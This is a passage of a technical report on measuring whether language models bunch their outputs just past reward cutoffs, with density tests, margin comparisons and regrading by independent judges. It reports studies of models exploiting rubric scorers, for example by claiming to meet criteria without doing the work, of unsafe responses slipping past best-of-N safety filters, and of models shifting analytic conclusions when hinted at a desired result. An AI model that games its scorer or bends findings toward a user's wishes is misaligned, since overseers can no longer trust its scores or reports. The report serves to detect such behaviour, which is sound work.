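In case A, the subtraction removes the bias completely, so the wide bins give the better estimate. In case B, it leaves an error of about 1 with the wide bins, because the competing cost also tilts the trained policy's density and the reference policy has no such cost. Wide bins also make it harder to tell a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise. A sensible rule is to report estimates for several bin widths and distrust an estimate that depends on the width.

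Large jumps like the one in case B may be common, since R/β is often large. For these, the developer can report a lower bound on the jump or measure it at an earlier checkpoint, which may still produce enough failing outputs. If the estimate is small, the developer should give its confidence interval to show how large a jump is consistent with the data.

The test by Cattaneo and colleagues requires no bins, but it assumes a positive density and enough observations on both sides of the cutoff. Case A meets these conditions, but case B effectively does not. The test statistic is based on the difference between the two densities, so the developer would have to calculate the log jump from the density estimates for each side.

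### Several outputs to one prompt

The standard errors above assume independent outputs. But eight answers to one prompt carry less information than eight answers to different prompts, because they may repeat the same flaw and, if the prompt is hard, are all likely to score low.

Suppose the 63 outputs just below the cutoff in case A came from nine prompts, seven from each. If chance determines which prompts contribute, the count is about as uncertain as a count of nine. Its relative error is 33 percent instead of 13, and the standard error of the log jump rises from 0.13 to at least 0.33.

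To correct the standard errors, the developer resamples whole prompts, drawing them at random with replacement, keeping all the trained and reference outputs for each one drawn, and recalculating the log jump and the margins. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives the standard errors. The correction can be large. In the Colombian procurement study, resampling whole groups of public bodies instead of individual ones raised the standard error almost fivefold.

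The test by Cattaneo and colleagues also assumes a random sample. A developer could satisfy this assumption by using one output per prompt, or could keep all the outputs and replace the test's standard error with one computed by resampling prompts. Their software's default jackknife standard error was more accurate than a simpler formula in their simulations, but it does not account for having several outputs from the same prompt.

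Resampling prompts cannot show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. Measuring this requires several training runs with different random seeds.

### Comparing the margins

The margin is how far a passing score lies above τ. It measures hugging directly and is much easier to estimate than a large log jump. In case B, the median margin is 0.21, compared with 0.41 under the reference policy. With 10,000 independent outputs from each policy, the standard error of the difference in medians is about 0.014, so the developer could measure the hugging precisely even if only one output fell just below the cutoff. Most of the error comes from the reference policy, which passes only about 1,590 times. In case A, the expected difference is zero, with a standard error of 0.015.

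When outputs come from many prompts, the developer should compare margins within each prompt or reweight the reference policy's passing outputs so that hard prompts have the same share as after training. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, reweighting lowers the reference policy's pooled median margin from 0.65 to 0.54, the same as the trained policy's, so the apparent hugging disappears.

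Hard prompts need many reference samples. If the reference policy passes 2 percent of the time, it takes about 1,000 samples to get 20 passing outputs. If it never passes, no comparison is possible. The developer should report how many prompts this excludes, since the gate may have changed the model most on those prompts.

Margins are also uninformative when scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models against rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. Late in their largest model's training on medical questions, its average training score was about 98 percent of the maximum. Their reward had no cutoff, but if it had one at 90 percent, no passing output could score more than 10 points above it. If more than half of each policy's passing outputs had the maximum score, both median margins would be 10 points, even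 if the policies behaved differently near the cutoff. A developer should therefore report the share of outputs at the maximum, and might need a scorer that distinguishes better among strong answers.

A median can also miss a small cluster near the cutoff. *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation* (Kubota and Sugasawa, 2025) develops a method for finding such clusters among customers who earn a reward by spending above a threshold. The bunching is diffuse because customers cannot control their spending exactly. The method treats observed spending as a mixture of two distributions, one for customers who respond to the threshold and one for those who do not. It estimates the non-responders' distribution from spending far from the threshold, then fits the mixture near the threshold. The responders' distribution can peak slightly away from the threshold, and the method does not need an empty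 range below the threshold.

In a simulation with moderate bunching, the method's average error in estimating the threshold's effect was 0.78, compared with 3.31 for an ordinary regression-discontinuity estimate. When bunching was sparser, the errors were 1.79 and 3.50. These simulations favour the method because the data came from a mixture of two groups, as it assumes.

For a language model, the two parts could be the reference policy's passing scores and an additional cluster just above the cutoff τ, and the size of the cluster would measure hugging. This method would suit a system that revises each answer until it passes, since some answers would pass at the first attempt and others would gather near the cutoff. The developer should fit only the passing scores, because a step reward can make failing outputs rarer at every distance below the cutoff.

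### Coarse and noisy scores

Rubric scores are rarely continuous. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses science questions with 6 to 11 criteria each. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted average of these decisions.

The possible scores then differ between questions. If a question has six equally weighted criteria and the cutoff is 0.7, an answer must meet five to pass, so the lowest passing score is 0.83. With ten criteria, an answer can pass with exactly 0.7. A pooled histogram would have gaps and heaps that come from the rubrics alone, which is another reason to compare the two policies within prompts.

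On a coarse scale, the developer can take the log ratio of the number of answers at the lowest passing score to the number at the highest failing score, then subtract the reference policy's log ratio as before. At the optimum for a plain step reward, this still gives R/β. But a reward that rises steadily with the score would also raise this ratio. The developer can distinguish the two by checking the ratios between other adjacent scores, since a step reward should change only the ratio across the cutoff, while a steadily rising reward should change the others too.

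A different scorer can avoid the problem. Xie and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that an answer meets each criterion from a small language model's internal activations. They used these probabilities as rewards without rounding them to yes or no, so the scores could take many more values.

Scorers also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues checked 600 decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4o on a different set of questions with six criteria each. People agreed with 90.9 percent of the decisions, weighted by the importance of the criteria. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. If each decision had a 9 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 43 percent of six-criterion scores would contain at least one error. Many answers that pass by a single criterion could therefore fail if scored again.

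How scoring errors affect the histogram depends on whether the scorer repeats them. The developer can check this by scoring a few hundred outputs several times each. If the scores hardly change, the break at τ should remain visible even if many scores are wrong, but if they vary between readings, the break will be blurred. With R/β at 3 and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log ratio of trained to reference density in true scores rises by at most 0.24 over any interval of 0.1, instead of jumping by 3 at τ.

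A density test could easily miss such a gradual response. Averaging 16 readings of each output would reduce the standard deviation of the error to about 0.125 and make the rise easier to see, but it would not reveal a break, because the true scores have none. A steep rise around τ, together with larger margins than under the reference policy, would be the sign of this response.

### Moving the cutoff

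A break at 7.0 is better evidence of a response to the gate if it moves when the gate does. The developer can retrain from the same reference policy with τ at 7.5, changing nothing else. The added break should then appear at 7.5 and not at 7.0. Economists had a similar check each January with the Colombian thresholds, but a developer can choose when to move the gate and by how much.

Retraining without the gate tests whether other parts of the reward affect the margin. In case B, removing the gate eliminates the break, and only about one output in 700 still passes. But their median margin remains 0.21, because the competing penalty causes the hugging and the gate only makes passing outputs common. Removing the penalty and keeping the gate would return the median margin to 0.41. If the competing penalty were a length penalty, a developer who changed only the gate would miss the cause of the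 hugging.

Each of these checks needs at least one more training run, and preferably several, so that differences between random seeds are not mistaken for an effect of the cutoff. A developer could run the checks on a smaller model first.

A check that takes less work is to look for breaks at false cutoffs in the existing scores. Palomba and colleagues used a similar check after estimating how much accuracy changed where cases passed from the classifier to the human. They repeated the estimate at a false cutoff on each side of the real one. In the galaxy dataset, they found significant effects at false cutoffs as well, and concluded that the original estimates there needed caution. If a model's scores have breaks of similar size at 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5, the break at 7.0 is weak evidence of a response to the gate.

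### Regrading with an independent scorer

Even a clear break and small margins do not show whether the passing outputs are good. An independent scorer can check this, as the outside markers did for New York's exams.

A stricter scorer will lower the scores of both policies, so the comparison has to include reference outputs. For example, the developer could regrade 200 trained and 200 reference outputs that the training scorer placed between τ and τ + 0.1, matched by prompt where possible. If about half of each group is acceptable, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. The two groups should be equally good on each prompt if the trained policy has reached the optimum for a plain step reward and the scorer repeats its errors. If the trained outputs are worse, training has probably favoured answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

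Random scoring errors complicate this comparison. Suppose each policy's true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If one policy's average score is a point higher, its outputs' true scores will average about 0.2 higher than those of the other policy's outputs with the same recorded score. This could hide a real decline in quality, so the developer should match outputs on the average of several scores for each output.

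Regrading at several checkpoints can also show when quality starts to fall. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to supply the training rewards and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, as an independent judge. Every 20 training steps, both models graded the same answers to questions from outside the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per input token, too much to use for every training reward.

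On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The independent score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the independent score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent at step 600. The training judge's mistakes almost all favoured the model. In at most 3.1 percent of cases, it rejected a criterion that the independent judge accepted.

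Yang and colleagues rely on the judges' scores moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap between them, because a constant difference in strictness could produce a gap but not opposite trends. The independent judge's errors could still have changed with the model's style. A real decline in quality is more plausible, though, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

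*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions, and regraded answers with the same judge under stricter instructions. One model learned to copy complete answers from a teacher model that had the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the first model's answers for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, compared with 1.7 percent of the second's.

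The researchers then told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone, and regraded the flagged answers. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Since only flagged answers could lose points, the first model's flagged answers must have lost about 0.57 on average.

This design could miss an exploit that used different words. Unflagged answers kept their original grades, so it also doesn't show how much the stricter instructions would have lowered the scores of honest answers. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer and had to quote evidence for the criteria about content. The gap between the two methods was much smaller, 0.682 against 0.735 for the smaller of two models. The judge was different, and the checkpoints may have been too, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason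 for caution about the exact size of the fall to 0.404.

Neither study used a cutoff, so neither measured threshold hugging. But they show that a model can exploit a scorer without scores bunching near any particular value. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. An answer that only claimed to contain the derivation and meet the criteria received the full score of 1.000, while the other model's answer, which gave explicit formulas, received 0.648. With a gate at 0.7, the first answer would have passed by the widest possible margin and the second would have failed.

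A developer who regraded only outputs near τ would miss such an exploit. The independent scorer should therefore regrade a random sample of all passing outputs, with extra outputs from just above τ if hugging is the main concern.

### Reading the measurements together

The table below gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results. "Added jump" is the trained policy's log jump minus the reference policy's, and the margin is relative to the reference policy's margin on the same prompts. The independent score compares passing outputs with reference outputs that received the same training score. Retraining with a different cutoff is still the best way to confirm that the gate caused the pattern.

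| Added jump at τ | Margin | Independent score | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Same | Same | The gate made passing outputs more common without changing their mix, as in case A |
| Large | Smaller | Same | Threshold hugging by outputs that are as good as their scores suggest, as in case B with a sound scorer |
| Large | Smaller | Lower | Threshold hugging, with outputs that exploit the scorer's errors near the cutoff |
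| Large or none | Larger | Lower | An exploit that carries scores well past the cutoff |
| None | Larger | Same or higher | General improvement, or a response to a gate with a noisy scorer |
| None | Smaller | Same | Another part of the reward is lowering scores, or random scoring errors have hidden the break |
| None, but both policies have a break | Same | Same | A natural peak or a preference for round scores |
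| None | Same | Same | No detectable response, if the sample is large enough to rule out a meaningful one |

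## What models do when training or instructions set a cutoff

A density test requires the score of each output on both sides of a cutoff. Researchers have set many cutoffs for language models, but usually for reasons unrelated to bunching, and they tend to report averages and shares rather than individual scores. Their results on length limits, safety filters and statistical significance are therefore only indirect evidence about whether models bunch at cutoffs.

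### Limits on the length of a response

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, which takes time and money. Developers can shorten the working by training with a limit on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. If a response reaches the limit, the program cuts it off and rewards it like a wrong answer. The limit is therefore a notch, because the reward for a correct response drops suddenly there. As with a tax notch, the favourable side is below the limit. A penalty that began at the limit and grew with each further token would create a kink instead.

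Training runs that are not about length also have such limits. For example, *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for keeping a model's reasoning varied during training, limits each response to 3,072 tokens.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three response-length limits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all far below its original maximum of 32,768 tokens. A correct answer within the limit earned a reward of 1, a wrong or overlong answer −0.5, and an answer in an invalid format −1. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of math problems, and the 2024 AIME, a much harder contest for school students, along with an average that also includes two other problem sets.

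| Limit in training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.9% | 28.9% | 15,956 | 83.9% | 5,042 |
| 8,192 | 55.3% | 24.8% | 4,465 | 81.8% | 1,795 |
| 6,144 | 52.3% | 20.2% | 2,821 | 80.9% | 1,351 |
| 4,096 | 49.4% | 19.2% | 2,481 | 77.7% | 1,054 |

With the limit at 8,192 tokens, responses became 71 percent shorter on average and accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. On the AIME it fell by 4.1 points, which is little more than one of the contest's 30 questions. Harder problems need longer working, and before training over 75 percent of the model's AIME responses exceeded that limit, compared with 15 percent on MATH500.

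With the limit at 4,096, accuracy fell by 9.7 points on the AIME and by 9.4 points on the AMC, an easier contest. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call the AIME drop by far the largest, but the difference is clearer in relative terms, since the model lost a third of its accuracy on the AIME and 13 percent on the AMC.

### What average lengths can rule out

The average length caps the share of responses that can be near the 8,192-token limit. If a share s of responses have at least 7,373 tokens (90 percent of the limit), the average must be at least 7,373s. The MATH500 average is 1,795 tokens, so at most 24 percent of responses can be that long. On the AIME the maximum is 61 percent, so the average doesn't rule out heavy bunching there.

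The averages also allow a rough test for hugging on MATH500. Before training, responses averaged 5,042 tokens, and 15 percent were over the limit. If those averaged 16,000 tokens, the rest must have averaged about 3,100. The trained model's responses averaged only 1,795. For the original responses within the limit to have been that short, the ones over it would have to have averaged about 23,400 tokens. So the trained responses were probably farther from the limit than the original responses that fitted, which is the opposite of hugging. However, this comparison mixes correct and wrong answers, which may differ in length.

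One reason training could shorten responses this much is that a model can't fix the exact length of its working when it starts to write, so aiming just below the limit would produce many overlong responses. If lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a policy averaging 1,000 tokens below the limit would exceed it 16 percent of the time. A policy averaging 2,000 tokens below would exceed it about 2 percent of the time.

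The training method can also favour short answers regardless of the limit. The usual form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each response. If two correct responses have the same advantage, each token in a 1,000-token response gets four times the weight of each token in a 4,000-token response. A model trained this way could keep shortening its responses long after nearly all of them fit within the limit.

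### Why a spike at the limit is not bunching

When the program cuts a response off at 8,192 tokens, the log records a length of exactly 8,192. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the response would have been longer by an unknown amount.

In the training runs by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the length limit at first cut off over 45 percent of responses, and it still cut off more than 10 percent after 200 steps. A histogram of the recorded lengths would have a tall spike at the limit, in the same place as bunching at a tax notch. But unlike taxpayers who bunch at a notch to pay the lower tax, these responses receive the penalty. The spike also shrinks as the model adapts to the limit, whereas bunching would grow.

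Suppose a program cuts off 1,000 of 10,000 logged responses at 8,192 tokens, and 20 responses finish naturally in each of the last few 100-token bins. The final bin then holds 1,020 responses, and a bunching estimator would give an excess of 1,000 when the true excess is zero. The log should record whether each response finished naturally, so that the developer can exclude the cut-off responses from the estimate.

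Removing them does not make a density test possible, because no response in the training log finished beyond the limit. The developer has to sample the trained policy again with a much higher limit. At the KL optimum, a response that would have run past the old limit has had its probability multiplied by exp(−0.5/β)/Z, the same factor as for a wrong answer that fits. For a correct answer that fits, the factor is exp(1/β)/Z. If q is the share of the reference policy's responses near the limit that are correct, the log jump for one prompt, counted from the long side to the short side, is

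ln[1 − q + q · exp(1.5/β)].

With β at 0.5, the jump is 1.9 if 30 percent of the responses near the limit are correct and 2.8 if 80 percent are. It depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the reward and β, because the limit doesn't change the reward for a wrong answer. A developer should test correct and wrong responses separately, and should find a jump of 1.5/β in the correct ones and none in the wrong ones.

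### The same limit with a different training method

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token limit on responses and gave no reward to any response that exceeded it. They sampled 16 responses to each question. Early in training, all 16 received no reward on nearly half of the questions, mostly because every response was too long.

When all 16 responses to a question earn the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from that question. If each response has a 5 percent chance of being both correct and short enough, all 16 fail 44 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, they all fail 85 percent of the time. At the KL optimum, the reward would multiply the odds of success on these hard questions by the same factor as on easy ones. In practice, the model may hardly respond to the length limit on the questions where its responses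 are longest.

Later in training, all 16 responses succeeded on nearly 40 percent of the questions. These were typically easy questions with short answers, and the average length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues think the model had overfitted to the easy questions. When they replaced every question on which all 16 responses earned the same reward, the average length fell at first and then rose again, which they describe as the model learning to use its whole token budget.

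Part of that rise may come from the choice of questions. As the model improves, more of the easy questions drop out of the batch, and the harder ones that remain need longer answers. The average length can then rise even if the model's answers to each question stay the same length. To rule this out, a developer would have to sample both versions of the model on one fixed set of questions and compare answer lengths question by question.

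DLER also divides rewards by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, rather than separately for each question as GRPO does. This would make the predicted log jump the same for every question in the batch. In a comparison on the AIME, accuracy fell steadily with GRPO's scaling. With batch-wide scaling, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 percent higher, with about the same number of tokens.

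With all its changes, DLER shortened responses by over 70 percent without losing accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the length penalty. If so, bunching near a limit would reflect the algorithm as much as the size of the notch, and a developer could not use it to measure how strongly the model responds to rewards in general.

### Length rewards that suit a density test better

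Liu, Zhou and colleagues developed a reward called LASER that avoids most of the censoring. A correct response earns a bonus of 0.5 if its length is within a target, such as 4,096 tokens, but responses can run to 16,384 tokens. Few reach that maximum, so a histogram of lengths would show finished responses on both sides of the target.

The bonus goes only to correct responses, so wrong responses of the same length can serve as a comparison group. At the KL optimum, the log density of correct responses would jump by 0.5/β at the target, while that of wrong responses would not. A jump of the same size in both groups would suggest a cause other than the bonus. Testing this requires the length and correctness of each response from both the trained model and the reference policy. The researchers have released their models, code and data, so others could generate the responses.

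A later version, LASER-D, would be harder to test for bunching because its length targets follow the model's own response lengths. It sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions, and revises them about every 20 steps by checking how many of the model's responses would fit. Responses could therefore lie near a target because the program moved the target to them. LASER-D raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 points while cutting response length by 63 percent.

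Some length rewards have a kink instead of a notch. L1-Exact, one such reward that Liu, Zhou and colleagues compare with theirs, subtracts α for each token a response is above or below a target length. At the KL optimum, the logarithm of the ratio of trained to reference density would rise by α/β per token up to the target and fall by α/β per token beyond it. Lengths would gather around the target without a jump in this ratio, so the developer would have to test for a change of 2α/β in the slope of its logarithm instead.

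### Choosing the best response that passes a safety filter

A cutoff that played no part in training can also affect which responses users receive. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that draws N responses to a prompt from a fixed policy. One model scores each response for safety from 0 to 1, and the system rejects those that score below a cutoff b. A second model scores the rest for quality, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

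The safety model sometimes accepts an unsafe response. If such responses also tend to score very high on quality, the system is more likely to return one when it draws more candidates. Wachi and colleagues call this safety hacking.

A safety model with a small average error can still let this happen. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the safety score's root-mean-square error is 0.05, measured against a true value of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. An unsafe response that passes has an error of at least 0.5. The share of such responses can therefore be at most 0.05²/0.5², or 1 percent. If that 1 percent outscores every safe response on quality, the system returns an unsafe response whenever it draws at least one, which has probability

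1 − 0.99^N.

This is 1 percent for a single draw, 63 percent for 100 draws and over 99 percent for 500.

Even when quality scores separate safe and unsafe responses less cleanly than this, the chance of returning an unsafe response can approach 1 as N grows. Wachi and colleagues prove that this happens if, among accepted responses, unsafe ones become sufficiently more common than safe ones at the highest quality scores. In their experiments with language models, they distinguished the chance that an unsafe response passes the filter from the chance that it then beats every safe candidate. The second chance grew with N and drove the increase in safety hacking.

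One remedy is to choose among the accepted responses at random, favouring high quality scores only moderately. Wachi and colleagues measure how far the choice departs from the mix of accepted responses with a coefficient C, which equals 1 if the quality scores have no influence. If a share κ of accepted responses is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √[(C − 1)κ(1 − κ)],

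however many candidates the system draws. With κ at 1 percent and C at 2, the bound is about 11 percent. This is far below the 99 percent that 500 draws could produce, but the method cannot remove the unsafe responses that the filter has already accepted.

The returned responses need not lie close to the safety cutoff. The system ranks accepted responses by quality, so if quality is unrelated to their safety scores, the returned response's safety score has the same distribution for every N. Safety scores will move towards the cutoff as N grows only if borderline responses tend to get higher quality scores, perhaps because a detailed answer to a risky question looks more helpful. Selection would then have a similar effect to the competing cost in case B.

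One of the proofs places an unsafe response exactly at the cutoff, b. The policy in it has only two possible outputs, one of which is unsafe and has a small probability ε, and Wachi and colleagues give the safety score's error as b√ε. An accepted unsafe output must score at least b, so the error can be this small only if the output scores exactly b. They chose this example to show how small the average error can be, so it is not evidence about where real responses lie.

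A density test on the returned responses would be useless here, because the filter itself creates a break at the cutoff. Comparing the safety scores of returned responses with those of all accepted candidates would be more informative. If the cutoff were 0.5, and accepted candidates averaged 0.8 but returned ones 0.6, the quality ranking would be favouring borderline cases. This comparison requires the safety score of every candidate and an independent judgment of which ones are unsafe.

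### Language models and the 5 percent threshold

Researchers now ask language models to analyse data, so models face the same significance threshold as the drug companies in the study of clinical trials. An analyst can respond to it by p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The experiments below show how models respond to a task and its instructions. They don't show what a reward with a cutoff would do to models, because nobody trained these models on a reward for significance.

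In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of researchers had already answered this question with the same data. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each worked through it 20 times. The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, giving each team or run equal weight.

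| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates in total | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Negative and significant | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Positive and significant | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

A negative estimate supports the hypothesis. Claude Code's significant estimates were mostly negative, but this does not by itself show that it was searching for support, because it produced significant negative estimates slightly less often than the human teams did. It differed from them mainly in producing few significant positive ones. The agents could also search the web, so they may have read earlier answers to the question.

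Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to confirm the hypothesis. This instruction hardly affected Codex. Claude Code's written conclusions changed substantially, but its estimates did not change as much, so a density test on those estimates could miss its response.

Comparing each conclusion with a rule fixed in advance would be a better check. In an example from Alizadeh and colleagues, the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. A run that found three and still claimed support would break the rule. If many runs found exactly four and few found three, the agents might have searched for the fourth. To test for that, a researcher would need the count from every run, with and without the instruction to confirm the hypothesis.

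Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested fourteen models on simulated data about hospital mergers and the prices of medical procedures. They built the true effect into the data, so they knew which conclusions were correct. Each model analysed the data under a neutral task description and under descriptions that hinted at a desired result. The models most likely to be right under the neutral description were often the most likely to change their conclusions when given a hint.

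Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model finds more defensible ways to analyse the data and better predicts what the user wants. A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. A model that is usually wrong under the neutral description may look steady only because it has few correct conclusions to lose.

This design would suit a density test well, because repeated runs under the neutral description provide the counterfactual distribution. If the hint made models search for significance, the distribution of z-scores should have a larger break at 1.96 with the hint than without it. Testing this would require the main z-score from every run, not just the conclusions.

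### When a researcher searches through models

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, study a case where a researcher uses a language model to label data and keeps changing the prompt or settings until the labels support the desired claim. They propose that the researcher publish the full procedure in advance and then run it on the next suitable model to be released.

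The researchers tested this on two tasks where the claim was false. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers presumed none were. In the second, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. Each day should have been the lower one about half the time. The researchers counted a setup as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

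Across 20 models and 11 setups, about 73 percent of the hacks on each task failed on the next model. In a preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed on the first new model.

The cutoff of 53 percent makes the diary result hard to interpret. The sample had 100 pairs of days, and a model that guessed at random would get 53 or more right about 31 percent of the time. A setup that reached the cutoff by luck would fail on the next model about 69 percent of the time, which is close to the reported 73 percent. The reported figure may therefore partly reflect luck that did not repeat. Thomas and colleagues note that significance at the 5 percent level would require 59 percent, and they also report results for other cutoffs.

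The distribution of these rates should not have a break at 53 percent, because the experiment used every setup regardless of its result. A break would appear if dishonest researchers published only the setups that worked. Detecting such a break would require the rates from many published studies.

### What the agents' own papers could reveal

Agents with a reason to exaggerate do not always do so. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two projects in which agents did research and wrote papers intended to meet the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It reports that a review of the agents' code and model calls found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results.

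Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. An author slightly over the limit can avoid this by cutting a few paragraphs, so the agents had ended up in something like a dominated region. Two papers are too few to show a pattern, but they do show that a model can miss a cutoff it could easily have met.

A larger collection is the set of 651 automated papers from the Social Catalyst Lab. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* introduces a post on whether agents p-hacked in them. The papers estimate the effects of real programmes, so a researcher could take the main z-score from each one and test for a break at 1.96.

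Whether such a test would detect p-hacking depends on how the agents search. Suppose none of the programmes had any effect, and each agent tried up to 20 independent analyses, stopped at the first significant one, and otherwise reported the last. The density of reported absolute z-scores would then be 34 times as high just above 1.96 as just below it, for the same reason that resits cause a break in exam marks. Among 651 papers, about 160 would have a z-score up to 0.2 above the cutoff and about 7 up to 0.2 below it. If each agent ran only one analysis and reported it, there would be about 12 above and 18 below.

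If each agent instead ran all 20 analyses and reported the strongest, 64 percent of the papers would have a significant result. The test would not detect this kind of p-hacking, because the density would have no break at 1.96.

Small samples are another obstacle. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applies a caliper test to studies by human researchers. The test checks whether more than half of the estimates in a narrow band around the cutoff are on the significant side. The standard band of 0.10 contained only three estimates, one of them significant. If estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, all three would be significant one time in eight. A researcher would need about 190 independent estimates in the band to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true share of 60 percent on the significant side.

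With a complete record of the agent's work, researchers would not have to infer the search from a histogram. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, then tests the resulting methods on data held back from the search. Researchers could use such a log to count the analyses behind each reported result. In the immigration study, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run. If these were independent and immigration had no effect, at least one would be significant in 93 percent of runs.
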